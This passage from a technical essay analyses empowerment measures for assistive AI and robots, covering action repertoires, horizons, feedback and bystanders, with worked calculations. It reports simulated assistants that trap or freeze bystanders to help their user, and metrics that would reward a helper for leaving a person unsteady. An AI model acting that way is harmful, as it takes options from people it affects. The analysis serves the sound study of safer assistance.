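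The minimum $B(s)$ comes from a guessing argument. Suppose an onlooker guesses that the person wanted whatever they ended up with. If the person attains their goal 90% of the time, the guess is right at least 90% of the time, so the onlooker can't be very unsure about the goal. With $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which the same events can satisfy, and an average failure rate of $e$, the simplest version is

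$$B=\log_2 N-H(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

as long as the person does at least as well as chance. This is the same formula as for the sip-and-puff tube. With four goals and 10% failures, it also gives 1.37 bits.

Applying the data-processing inequality to the middle of the chain takes more care over several steps than for a single command, because a person's actions then depend on what has already happened as well as on their goal. For example, someone might hope for heads or tails, watch a coin land, and press a button if they got their wish. An observer who sees both the coin and the button can tell which side the person hoped for, but the coin alone reveals nothing about it, so the button isn't simply a link between the goal and the coin. The arrow in $I(A\to\xi)$ stands for directed information, which avoids this problem. At each step, it counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next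 state, given everything that has already happened.

The chain doesn't guarantee the reverse, as both panels show. People can have high empowerment without their actions expressing their goals, and they can express a goal without attaining it. To see how often this matters in ordinary conditions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed. Empowerment and the information about the goal were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments. Two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, though the researchers compare their result to a coin flip. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable guide when everything a person can influence matters to them and they know how to influence it. In the crossed panel, only the second condition is unmet.

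### Knowing which button does what

Channel capacity was meant for engineers who know how their channel behaves. Its formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, including ways that make sense only to someone who knows exactly what each action does. An assistant that calculates a person's empowerment with this formula therefore assumes that the person knows what their actions do.

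Suppose a panel has four unlabeled buttons, each with a different effect, and the person doesn't know which is which. The formula gives them 2 bits of empowerment. But on the first press, what they want has no bearing on what they get, so they have no control in the ordinary sense. If they know what two of the buttons do but can't tell the other two apart, they can reliably choose between three results (the two they know and "one of the others"), which is 1.58 bits.

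The person may soon learn what the controls do. Someone who remembers the result of each press can learn all four buttons in three presses. In the rotated-mouse experiment, one participant needed only a trial or two to sense the angle. The crossed panel by the bed would probably confuse someone only once or twice, and the proof applies to it only while they still trust the labels. The error is more serious when there are many commands, when mistakes have serious consequences or when the person has trouble remembering.

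Leaving out the device also matters when the assistant can change the mapping itself. Suppose someone has learned a panel with four effects, and the assistant switches it to a completely different arrangement with five. The assistant estimates that this adds 0.32 bits of empowerment, but the person loses the 2 bits they had until they learn the new arrangement. An assistant that makes a change like this every day could leave them permanently confused while its estimate of their empowerment keeps rising.

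Effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour, solves only part of this problem. It falls if confusion makes their choices less varied or if they stop using the panel. But someone who always presses the wrong button still causes a different result for each goal, so their actions carry as much information as if they pressed the right one. A measure based on attaining goals, like Heitzig and Potham's, falls when the wires are crossed, but only if the assistant's model of the person includes their mistaken belief. In a model where they know about the crossed wires, they press the other button and succeed every time.

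The tests that Gopinath and colleagues gave their participants could provide the missing information. Suppose someone using the four-signal tube picks the wrong breath action 10% of the time, the tube misreads 10% of signals, and both kinds of error are spread evenly across the three wrong options. The capacity from intended command to registered signal is then 1.01 bits, compared with 1.37 when only the tube makes errors. The same calculation shows no loss for a person who always confuses a hard sip with a soft puff, because it assumes they can compensate by asking for the other command. To detect that mistake, the assistant has to check how often the person gets the result they intended.

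## Choosing the time span over which options are counted

A person's estimated empowerment depends on how far ahead the assistant looks, because ten commands through a breath tube can carry ten times as much information as one. The formula doesn't set this distance, called the horizon. Du and colleagues call it a hyperparameter, a setting the designer picks before training, and Salge and Polani call it the "central free parameter" of the calculation. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings that has a definite value only for a given horizon and measurement resolution.

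Designers usually state the horizon as a number of steps. These are the assistant's steps, and the person may act much more slowly.

### Matching the person's clock

Suppose an assistant updates its model ten times a second and the person gives one command every two seconds. A horizon of 20 steps covers two seconds, which is time for one command. If the person has five possible commands, they can convey at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, bits. If the model instead assumes they can choose a new command at every step, it allows up to 46.4 bits.

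More generally, if the assistant's step lasts $\delta$ seconds and the person needs $\tau$ seconds per command, a horizon of $T$ steps has room for

$$n=\frac{T\delta}{\tau}$$

commands, and the person's empowerment can't exceed $n\log_2|A|$ bits. To look five of this person's commands ahead, the assistant needs a horizon of 100 steps, and its model has to hold each command for 20 of them. With a horizon of only ten steps, half of all calculations would fall in a gap between commands. The estimate would then jump between 2.32 bits and zero depending on when the assistant made it.

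The horizon also has to be longer than the delay between a command and its effect. If an electric bed takes half a second to start moving, an assistant that looks less than half a second ahead wrongly concludes that the buttons do nothing.

In Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, the simulated Laggy pilot made a new choice only about once every seven steps. It was the only pilot that the empowerment bonus didn't help. This might be because the bonus assumed the pilot could choose more often than it did, but the bonus ignored the other pilots' limits too, and one pilot isn't enough to tell.

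### How errors grow with the horizon

If the assistant's model includes an action that the person can't perform, it treats that action as available at every step, so the overestimate of the upper limit on empowerment grows with the horizon. The limit is $T\log_2|A|$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $|A|$ is the number of actions. Assuming five actions instead of three raises it by 0.74 bits per step, from 4.8 to 7.0 bits over three steps and from 15.8 to 23.2 bits over ten.

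The error in the estimate may grow more slowly than the limit. Suppose a person on an open grid can stay put, roll forward or roll back, but the model also lets them move sideways. They can reach 7 cells in three steps and 21 in ten, while the model gives 25 and 221. The error rises only from 1.84 bits to 3.40 because many of the extra routes end in the same cell. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that counts the whole path rather than only the final cell. Every sequence of moves then leaves a different path, so the error grows as fast as the limit, from 2.2 bits to 7.4.

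A short horizon hides some errors completely. If the nearest stairs are eight cells away, a five-step estimate will be the same whether or not the model assumes the person can climb them.

The horizon can determine what help the person gets even when the repertoire of actions is correct. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formulas for the board of useless switches show this with four goals and three switches. Over one step, the person has 2.32 bits of empowerment with the goals and 2 with the switches, so the robot leaves the goals open. Over two steps, the person has 3.17 bits with the goals and 4 with the switches, so the robot blocks every goal and provides the switches.

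### A corridor and a slow walker

A wrong assumption about speed can hide help that the person needs. Suppose a person stands just outside a corridor six cells long, and an obstacle at the entrance forces them to take a detour that adds six cells. The robot can remove the obstacle. Only the person's own cell and the six corridor cells count as outcomes, and the horizon is 12 steps. (The layout is invented.)

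If the person walks one cell per step, they can reach all seven cells with or without the obstacle, since the far end of the corridor is exactly 12 cells away by the detour. Removing the obstacle therefore scores zero. If the person needs three steps per cell, they can cover only four cells in 12 steps. With the obstacle in place, they can't finish the detour, so their own cell is the only outcome. Without it, they can also reach four corridor cells. The count rises from one to five, a gain of 2.32 bits, but a robot that assumes the faster speed would calculate a gain of zero.

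The table gives the gain from removing the obstacle at other horizons.

| Horizon | One cell per step | One cell every three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 2.81 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 12 steps | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| 18 steps | 0 | 2.81 bits |
| 27 steps | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| 36 steps | 0 | 0 |

Assuming that someone moves three times as fast as they do has the same effect here as making the horizon three times as long, so a designer can't compensate for uncertainty about speed by lengthening the horizon. At 36 steps, even a robot that knows the slow walker's true speed has no reason to help, because the walker can get everywhere within that time. The detour adds 18 steps each time, but the formula counts only where the walker can be at the horizon, not how soon they could have got there.

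Adding the estimates for several horizons would give some credit for arriving sooner. With the horizons in the table, the robot would estimate a gain at either speed, and a larger gain for the slower person.

### What a short horizon leaves out

Salge and Polani call the time horizon a "critical limitation" of their proposal. They think a robot that maximises human empowerment might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit. To account for things that restrict people now but benefit them later, it would have to look much further ahead. They compare this with lawmaking, where environmental rules limit what people may do in the short term to prevent long-term damage. They conclude that the method is best suited to avoiding obstruction and interference that have immediate consequences.

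A splint is a smaller example of this. It limits what a hand can do this week so that the hand can do more next month. An assistant that looks only a few seconds or even a few days ahead would count removing the splint as help.

Harm can be delayed too. Suppose a robot unplugs a wheelchair's charger at night because it needs the socket. The owner loses nothing within the next minute, but eight hours later the battery is flat. At ten time steps a second, the loss is 288,000 time steps away.

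A short horizon also counts fewer options for people whose routes are long. Someone who walks may reach the garden by stairs three cells away, while a wheelchair user in the same room has to use a ramp 40 cells away. If the robot is penalized for removing options within 20 time steps, it avoids parking on the stairs but can park on the ramp without penalty. This can happen even when the model is right about both people's bodies.

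To reduce the extra computation that a longer horizon needs, Salge and Polani mention keeping only the most meaningful action sequences and building longer ones from those. They also suggest working at several time scales. For example, an assistant could treat "cross the room" as one action instead of simulating each movement.

Another possibility is to separate the time in which the person acts from the time at which results count. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines empowerment with two windows, one for actions and one for observations. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the definition as

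$$\mathfrak{E}^{a:b}_{c:d}=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d})$$

where the agent $\lambda$ acts from step $a$ to step $b$ and its observations count from step $c$ to step $d$. Neither paper is about assistance, but an assistant could use this to ask how much the person's actions in the next minute can affect tomorrow morning. That would reveal the value of access to the charger without simulating every choice they make overnight. The designer would have to choose four numbers instead of one, and model what happens between the two windows.

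An assistant can also keep a short horizon and add up the estimates for the states it expects the person to be in later. In the charger example, the person's one-minute empowerment will be very low in the morning, so a robot that includes the morning in its sum has a reason to leave the charger alone. Heitzig and Potham likewise aggregate their own measure of power over time. But designers usually give later estimates less weight. A common discount multiplies the weight by 0.99 at every step. At ten steps a second, a loss one minute away keeps only about a quarter of one percent of its full weight. The sum also depends on predicting where the person will go. If the model never predicts that they will use the ramp, no later estimate will reflect that the ramp is blocked.

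### A rule based on stopping time

*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) gives one of the few explicit rules for choosing a horizon. Its mobile robots estimate their own empowerment, defined as the logarithm of the volume of space they can reach without a collision. If the horizon is too long, every simulated path may end in a collision, and the estimate drops to its minimum. If it is too short, the paths barely differ. The paper therefore sets the horizon to the longest time the robot could need to stop from its top speed.

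They multiplied a robot's ordinary navigation reward by a term based on this estimate. In 100 simulated layouts, a drone trained with the most cautious setting passed an obstacle safely 99% of the time and took 7.63 seconds on average, compared with 82% and 6.56 seconds for one trained on the ordinary reward. The experiments varied the strength of the safety term but not the horizon, so they show that the rule can work but not that it is better than another choice.

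The rule does have the advantage of basing the horizon on the person's body. A powered wheelchair travelling at 2 metres per second that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs two seconds to stop, while someone walking can usually stop within a step. An assistant that has to keep out of people's way should use different horizons for the two. But a two-second horizon is far too short to include the ramp to the garden.

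### Fixed plans and corrections along the way

In Daubt and Redder's simulations, every path can end in a collision partly because each robot follows controls chosen in advance, whereas a driver who can see the wall would steer away from it. The original definition of empowerment has the same limitation because it uses fixed sequences of actions. In 2011, Philippe Capdepuy proposed a version with feedback, in which the agent can respond to what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* starts from the version with feedback, while *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses fixed sequences.

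If the results of actions are certain, feedback adds no empowerment, because the person can plan every action in advance. If the results are noisy, feedback can increase empowerment. Suppose a wheelchair bumps over a threshold and ends up facing either the kitchen or the bathroom, with equal probability. The person can then go straight ahead or turn round and go the other way. If they look first, they can get to whichever room they want, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. If they have to decide before the bump, either plan takes them to each room half the time, so they have 0 bits.

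An assistant that assumes fixed plans would calculate a gain of one bit from smoothing the threshold, although a person who looks already has that bit. An assistant that assumes feedback would calculate no gain, even for someone who can't tell which way the chair is facing. Neither assumption fits someone who notices 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, because that person chooses correctly 90% of the time and so has 0.53 bits.

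*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows how the error from fixed plans can grow with the horizon. In its "dangerous" grid world, a safe, narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells are coloured like a chessboard. The agent can move only left or right on cells of one colour, and only up or down on the other. Any other action sends it to a trap that it seldom escapes. Permitted moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe where it is soon loses track of which colour it is on.

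Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact empowerment for fixed sequences of one to six actions. Empowerment was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. An agent that could respond to what it observed learned to travel to different parts of the square. Gregor and colleagues conclude that fixed sequences tend to significantly underestimate empowerment.

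Assuming fixed plans therefore gives wrong estimates for people who are unsteady but attentive. Someone who often stumbles but always recovers can cross a large room, yet over a long horizon the formula may assign them more empowerment in a narrow passage than in the room. Lengthening the horizon to include slow routes then makes the estimate worse, unless the designer also accounts for feedback.

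Assuming feedback overestimates empowerment for people who can't notice a slip or respond in time. They might have poor eyesight or no feeling in their feet, or need two seconds to give a command while their wheelchair keeps rolling. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version also assumes perfect memory, so it overestimates empowerment for someone who forgets which doors they have already tried. Both versions overestimate it for a person who can't keep a long plan in mind, even when the result of every action is certain.

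A designer can let the modelled person look and choose again every $k$ steps. Setting $k$ to 1 gives full feedback, setting it to the whole horizon gives a fixed plan, and values in between give partial feedback. For the person who gives a command every two seconds, $k$ would be 20, so measuring their pace would give the designer both $k$ and the number of commands that fit into the horizon.

### The horizons that published methods use

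*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a horizon of three steps in all its experiments, but its estimate measures the effect of only one choice, because the simulated person's first action varies systematically and then everyone moves at random. A longer horizon therefore adds noise without adding choices. For someone with five moves on an open grid, this method gives 2.32 bits at one step, 1.22 at two and 0.71 at three, while the standard formula gives 2.32, 3.70 and 4.64. Since a longer horizon lowers one estimate and raises the other, a horizon that suits one method may not suit the other.

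*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the fixed horizon with a future step drawn at random, with nearer steps more likely. The draw falls about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead on average, where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is ten steps, or one second for an assistant that runs at ten steps a second. The same assistant would need $\gamma=0.995$ to look ahead an average of 20 seconds, the time taken by ten two-second commands. The random draw avoids a sharp cutoff, but the designer still has to choose a $\gamma$ that suits the person.

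The paper also proves that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on how well people do at their own goals, but only if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The proof assumes that the person can reach any state given unlimited time, so it does not cover permanent losses such as a lasting injury.

According to the same paper, earlier empowerment methods for assistive interfaces looked only one step ahead. That can be enough to judge whether a command gets through, but not where it leads, as one set of Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander data showed.

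In Ellis and colleagues' system for programmers, the span depends on how predictable the text is. The assistant proposes the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would write 13 words if each had a probability of 0.95, but only three if each had a probability of 0.8. This lets the assistant write predictable passages and leave the decisions to the programmer. However, the span does not depend on how quickly the programmer reads or types.

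Few experiments have tested how much the choice of horizon matters. The closest is Franzmeyer and colleagues' trial of the Assistance via Empowerment code at 1, 3 and 12 steps, in which no single horizon worked on both grids. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* finds that an assistant that considers only the next estimate does far worse than one that also plans for later ones, but this comparison varies how far ahead the assistant plans, not how far ahead the person's outcomes count. Neither experiment varies the person's speed. A direct test would slow the simulated person in Du and colleagues' grid to one move every three steps, leave the assistant's model unchanged, and compare the results at several horizons.

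## Bystanders whose abilities the assistant does not know

Bystanders are people whom an assistant affects but wasn't built to help, such as the people a powered wheelchair passes in a corridor. An assistant that is supposed to protect their empowerment has to assume an action repertoire for each of them, as it does for its user. A designer can time how fast the wheelchair's owner gives commands and set the horizon to match, but has no such measurements for bystanders.

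### What the assistant can't learn about a passer-by

An assistant has less information about a bystander's abilities than about its user's. Gopinath and colleagues could test each participant's breath control before correcting it, and Liu and colleagues had the results of standard occupational therapy tests. The assistant sees a passer-by for only a few seconds and has no test results for them. Users also send it commands through a joystick or other interface, but it can only observe a bystander's movements. Someone who stops at the foot of a staircase may be unable to climb it or may be waiting for a friend.

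An assistant usually has one user but may meet many bystanders, all with different bodies. Even if it knew a bystander's diagnosis, it would know little about what that person can do. One person with a spinal cord injury uses a manual wheelchair, another uses a powered one, and a third walks with difficulty.

Delivery robots already encounter people with unknown abilities on pavements. According to Policy Options magazine, a woman in Pittsburgh said in 2019 that a robot had stopped her from getting her wheelchair onto the pavement after she crossed a busy intersection. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes the man as saying that the robot blocked him wherever he moved and then cut him off. The company, Serve Robotics, replied that it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely. Nothing suggests that these robots calculate empowerment,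 but a robot that did would encounter the same people.

Data on such encounters are scarce. Researchers on an Arizona campus recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots in five days in 2021, and found the robots mostly to blame. According to Policy Options, most studies have been small field observations like this one, which can't capture exceptional situations. An encounter with a wheelchair user may well be such a situation.

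### Help that takes options from someone else

Many empowerment assistants don't account for bystanders. Yang, Zhang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner studied the consequences in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (November 2025, revised 2026). They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids. The user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither reward depends on the other.

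By their definition, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment with it than they would have had with a reference assistant:

$$\mathcal{E}_B(\text{reference assistant})-\mathcal{E}_B(\text{trained assistant})>0$$

where $\mathcal{E}_B$ is the bystander's empowerment. Like the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues recommend, this comparison is counterfactual, so it doesn't blame the assistant when a bystander wanders into a dead end on their own.

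Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts in four conditions. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of them, depending on its objective and abilities. These rates don't show how often such harm would occur in an ordinary building. The program that generates the layouts traps the user among boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route, so the user always starts with much to gain and the bystander with much to lose. The harm also requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

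Yang and colleagues also designed four grids by hand, including one where the assistant can push and pull boxes. There, the assistant makes room for the user by pushing a box that then traps the bystander in a hallway, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. It could pull the box back afterwards but never does, because its objective does not reward doing so. When the assistant can only push, it helps the user less but harms the bystander about as much. Limiting an assistant's abilities therefore does not reliably protect bystanders.

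This measure of harm has the same weakness as the penalty on lost empowerment. If a wheelchair user can climb stairs in the model, the measure could show no loss when a robot blocks the lift in a real building.

### A bystander who moves at random

The assistant's assumptions about the bystander also affect its estimate of the user's empowerment, because the user and bystander can get in each other's way. The assistant assumes the bystander moves at random, but in the simulation the bystander plans a route to their goal and follows it.

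This difference may have mattered when the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps. With a horizon of three steps, a frozen bystander has no empowerment. An assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for the empowerment assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it expected them to move at random.

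In an invented example, the user can stay put or step into any of four neighbouring cells, one of which is a doorway that the bystander can also reach. If both try to enter the doorway, the bystander gets in and the user stays where they are. If the bystander is certain to take the doorway, the user has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. Freezing the bystander restores the fifth outcome and adds 0.32 bits. If the bystander instead chooses at random among five moves, they take the doorway only a fifth of the time, so the user has 2.18 bits and freezing the bystander adds only 0.14.

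A wrong assumption about the bystander may have protected them here. With a more accurate model, this assistant might freeze people more often, because its objective would still not count what they lose. In one of the hand-designed grids, it learned to freeze the bystander despite the wrong assumption, and did so more often as training went on.

### Keeping away from people

Some robots protect their own empowerment as well as people's, so their assumptions about a person affect how close they come to that person. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* shows that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict accurately, so an agent that maximises its own empowerment keeps its distance.

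Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down whenever a human comes too near, and mapped its empowerment under two assumptions about where the human would go next. With the more accurate prediction, the robot could stay closer to the human without losing empowerment, as long as it kept to the side they were moving away from. By the same reasoning, a robot that has learned mostly from people on foot may keep further away from a wheelchair user, because it predicts their turns badly. That would give the user more room, but the robot would be less likely to be near enough to hold a door.

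The game companion that ignored most of its player's injuries also had this problem. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) puts it in a simple dungeon game, where each character can step in any of four directions, shoot or do nothing. The companion scores each possible action by a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), its own influence on what the player perceives (0.3) and its own empowerment (0.2).

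The companion assumed that the player was equally likely to take any available action, including shooting the companion. As a result, it tended to flee from the player it was meant to support. Suppose it has one health point left and is choosing between two spots based only on its own empowerment. The first spot gives it 3 bits but is in the player's line of fire. The second gives it 2.7 bits and is out of range. If the player shoots one time in six, the first spot is worth 2.5 bits on average, so the companion chooses the second.

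Guckelsberger and colleagues solved this with a "trust" assumption. When the companion predicts what the player will do next, it ignores any action that has more than a set probability of reducing the companion's empowerment to zero. The first spot in the example is then worth the full 3 bits, so the companion stays. The assumption only matters when the companion is close to death, because otherwise no single action can take away all of its options.

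The companion applies the trust assumption after calculating empowerment, so the player's ability to shoot still counts towards the player's own empowerment. With bystanders, a robot needs to know both what a person is likely to do and what they are able to do. Trust is an assumption about intentions, and a well-meaning person with poor balance can still fall against a robot. A robot that ignores such accidents because it trusts people would come too close to them.

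The evidence for the companion is weak. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed a few scenarios, chose the weights by trial and error, and described what the companion did. A later master's thesis at Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions*, tested the method in 39,240 simulated games on 120 maps, with a planning program as the player. A version meant to hinder the player lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. The companion's good behaviour in the original scenarios may therefore depend on how the researchers set up those scenarios.

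### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy for the harm that Yang and colleagues found is to have the assistant maximise joint empowerment, their term for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 variations of the grid with the hallway. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every variation, but the goal's position changed, as did the position of a key that each person had to pick up first.

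An assistant that counted only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. With joint empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The researchers had expected joint empowerment to fail as a remedy.

However, across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that worked only for them, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original layout, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is a good one, because that depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

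They also warn that joint empowerment would be difficult with several bystanders, because it requires "strong, potentially unrealistic assumptions" about how well the assistant knows each bystander's action space. Their test avoids this difficulty because everyone on the grid has the same moves. The test shows that counting bystanders can protect them when the assistant is right about what they can do.

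The crowd-navigation robot of van der Heiden and colleagues takes several bystanders into account, using a single model of movement for all of them. In one run, the robot waited to let three pedestrians pass, and all five pedestrians had reached their goals by the time it reached its own. In the same situation, only two had arrived when a rival robot reached its goal, but the rival finished 1.3 seconds earlier, which gave the pedestrians less time. The researchers leave crowds of varying size and pedestrians who behave differently from one another to future work.

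### A ramp, a staircase and two people

With people whose bodies differ, a sum can hide who loses. Suppose a robot has to leave a cart in front of either a ramp or a staircase. Two people are on the ground floor, one who walks and one who uses a wheelchair. There are 4 places on the ground floor and 12 on the floor above, which both the ramp and the stairs lead to. The stairs also lead to a gallery with 4 more places. The robot gives both people the same repertoire, including climbing stairs. (The building is invented.)

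| Cart blocks | Estimate for each person | Estimated sum | Walker's true empowerment | Wheelchair user's true empowerment | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 4.32 bits | 8.64 bits | 4.32 bits | 2.00 bits | 6.32 bits |
| Stairs | 4.00 bits | 8.00 bits | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits | 8.00 bits |

The robot blocks the ramp, so the wheelchair user can no longer leave the ground floor. Even a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero, because in the robot's model both people can still get everywhere by the stairs. Compared with blocking the stairs, blocking the ramp leaves the wheelchair user with 2 bits less empowerment and the walker with 0.32 bits more.

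*Be Considerate* (2021) describes learning agents that can treat the effects of their actions on different individuals or groups differently, but giving the wheelchair user more weight would not change the decision here. With a weight of $w$ on the wheelchair user, the robot compares $4.32(1+w)$ with $4(1+w)$, and the first is always larger. If the robot knew that the wheelchair user couldn't climb stairs, it would compare $4.32+2w$ with $4+4w$, and any weight above 0.16 would keep the ramp clear.

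The designer could instead set a floor, a level below which the robot may not let anyone's empowerment fall. Blocking the ramp leaves the wheelchair user with 2 bits, so a floor of 3 bits should rule it out. But the robot estimates that they would still have 4.32 bits, so the floor doesn't stop it from blocking the ramp.

More elaborate ways of combining the two estimates fail for the same reason. The robot estimates that both people are better off if it blocks the ramp, so any rule that gives a higher score when everyone's estimate is higher will favor blocking it. This includes Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse rule, which gives extra weight to those with the least power.

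Weights and floors can still help in other situations. The next table compares a plain sum with two remedies: doubling the wheelchair user's weight and setting a floor of 3 bits.

| Situation | Plain sum | Double weight | Floor of 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, robot assumes the wheelchair user can climb stairs | Blocks the ramp | Blocks the ramp | Blocks the ramp |
| Cart, correct model, seven walkers | Blocks the ramp | Blocks the stairs | Blocks the stairs |
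| One key to give, robot assumes the wheelchair user can climb stairs | Tie | Wheelchair user gets the key | Tie |

In the second situation, the robot has the right repertoire for everyone, but seven walkers share the building with one wheelchair user. If the robot blocks the ramp, each walker gains 0.32 bits. Their total gain of 2.25 bits outweighs the 2 bits that the wheelchair user loses. Giving the wheelchair user's empowerment double weight prevents the robot from blocking the ramp, but this would not be enough with 13 or more walkers. The 3-bit floor works for any number of walkers. However, it would be useless if someone had less than 3 bits whatever the robot did, because every choice would break the rule.

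In the third situation, the building has no ramp or gallery, and the robot has a key to a ground-floor room with 4 more places, which it can give to only one person. The key is worth 1 bit to the wheelchair user, who can reach 4 places, and 0.32 bits to the walker, who can reach 16. But a robot that assumes the wheelchair user can climb stairs counts 16 places for both, so it values the key equally for each of them. Any extra weight on the wheelchair user then leads the robot to give them the key. Weighting can help here because the robot is right that the key would help the wheelchair user and only underestimates how much.

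To apply a weight, the robot has to know who should get it. If it can recognise a wheelchair, it could instead remove climbing the stairs from the actions it assumes that person can take, and it would then choose correctly with both the cart and the key. Someone with a heart condition may be just as unable to climb the stairs, but a robot that sees them for a few seconds cannot tell.

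## Estimating abilities from behaviour and acting while unsure of them

An assistant that lives with a person for months could learn a lot about their abilities from what they do, unlike a robot that only passes them in a corridor. Several methods use the person's behaviour, or a model of it, instead of a hand-written list of actions the person can take. Each method replaces one assumption about the person with another.

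### Measuring the influence people actually have

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment from a record of what happened, without a simulator or a model of the person. The assistant trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. The first takes the state, the assistant's action and the person's action, the second takes only the state and the assistant's action, and the third takes a later state. The networks learn to match each moment in a batch to the later state that followed it.

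Once they do this well, the difference between their matching scores approximates

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a_R)}$$

plus a constant that makes no difference to the assistant's choices. Here $s^+$ is the later state, $a_R$ the assistant's action and $a_H$ the person's. The ratio is large when the person's action made the later state much more likely than it would otherwise have been. Its average is the information the person's actions carry, and the assistant learns by trial and error to act in ways that keep it high.

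The paper tested this on Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the new assistant ended up about as good as Assistance via Empowerment but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while Assistance via Empowerment did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The paper then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant helped a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. These are the average scores:

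| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Assistance via Empowerment | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant did at least as well as both competing methods in two of the kitchens, so it is the fairer comparison. The new method beat it by 21% to 40%. That is decent evidence that the estimate works in complicated settings, but the people in the paper were all simulated and, unlike the pilots in Du and colleagues' study, had not been impaired.

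The method needs to know what the person did separately from what happened as a result, and the two can be hard to separate. The person from earlier has four directions to move in and slips 30% of the time. If they choose evenly among the directions and the record contains the moves they intended, their effective empowerment is 0.64 bits. But a camera only records which way they went. If the assistant treats that as their action, every action matches its result and the estimate is 2 bits, as if they had no tremor.

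### Disuse that looks like inability

Effective empowerment solves the narrow door problem. The robot gets no credit for opening a door that the person can't fit through, because the person never goes through it and so their actions carry no more information than before.

The trouble is that the same thing happens with a door they could use but seldom do. Imagine a room with two open doors, and someone who takes the left one 99% of the time. Each trip through the right-hand door contributes $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or 6.64 bits, because it was so unlikely, but it happens only once in a hundred trips. A trip through the left-hand door contributes 0.01 bits. The average is

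$$0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}+0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}=0.08\text{ bits}$$

The standard formula gives 1 bit, since both doors are open and the person can use either. A robot that parks in front of the right-hand door takes away 1 bit by the standard formula but only 0.08 bits by effective empowerment. If the door is a fire exit that the person has never used, effective empowerment gives it no value. While the robot is parked there, the person can't use the door, so the record of their behaviour can't correct the estimate.

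The paper presents its focus on actual behaviour as an advantage because it helps people reach the states they want instead of all possible states. That seems right for everyday convenience. But the paper's proof that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on how well people do assumes that their goals are spread evenly over all states, which doesn't seem to fit someone who takes the same door 99% of the time.

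### Counting where another agent goes

Franzmeyer and colleagues reward a helper for the amount of "choice" available to the leader, the agent it helps. They measure choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader has any chance of being in after a given number of steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after those steps, so unlikely states count for less. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. All three depend on the leader's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state.

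Discrete choice avoids the problem with the two doors, because it counts a door used 1% of the time as fully as any other. But Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a noisily rational leader, one that favours better actions without ruling any out. Every action on the leader's list then has some probability, so the count again depends on what is on the list. The designer could count only the places the assistant has seen the person visit, but the assistant would need to watch 299 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the person use, even once, a door they choose 1% of the time.

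Entropic choice has a different fault. As Franzmeyer and colleagues point out, it equals the information the leader's actions carry only if the result of every action is certain. Someone who always tries to walk straight ahead, but slips 30% of the time, equally often in each of three other directions, has 1.36 bits of entropic choice, all of it from slipping. If the helper stopped them slipping, the figure would fall to zero. A helper that maximises entropic choice would therefore have a reason to leave them unsteady.

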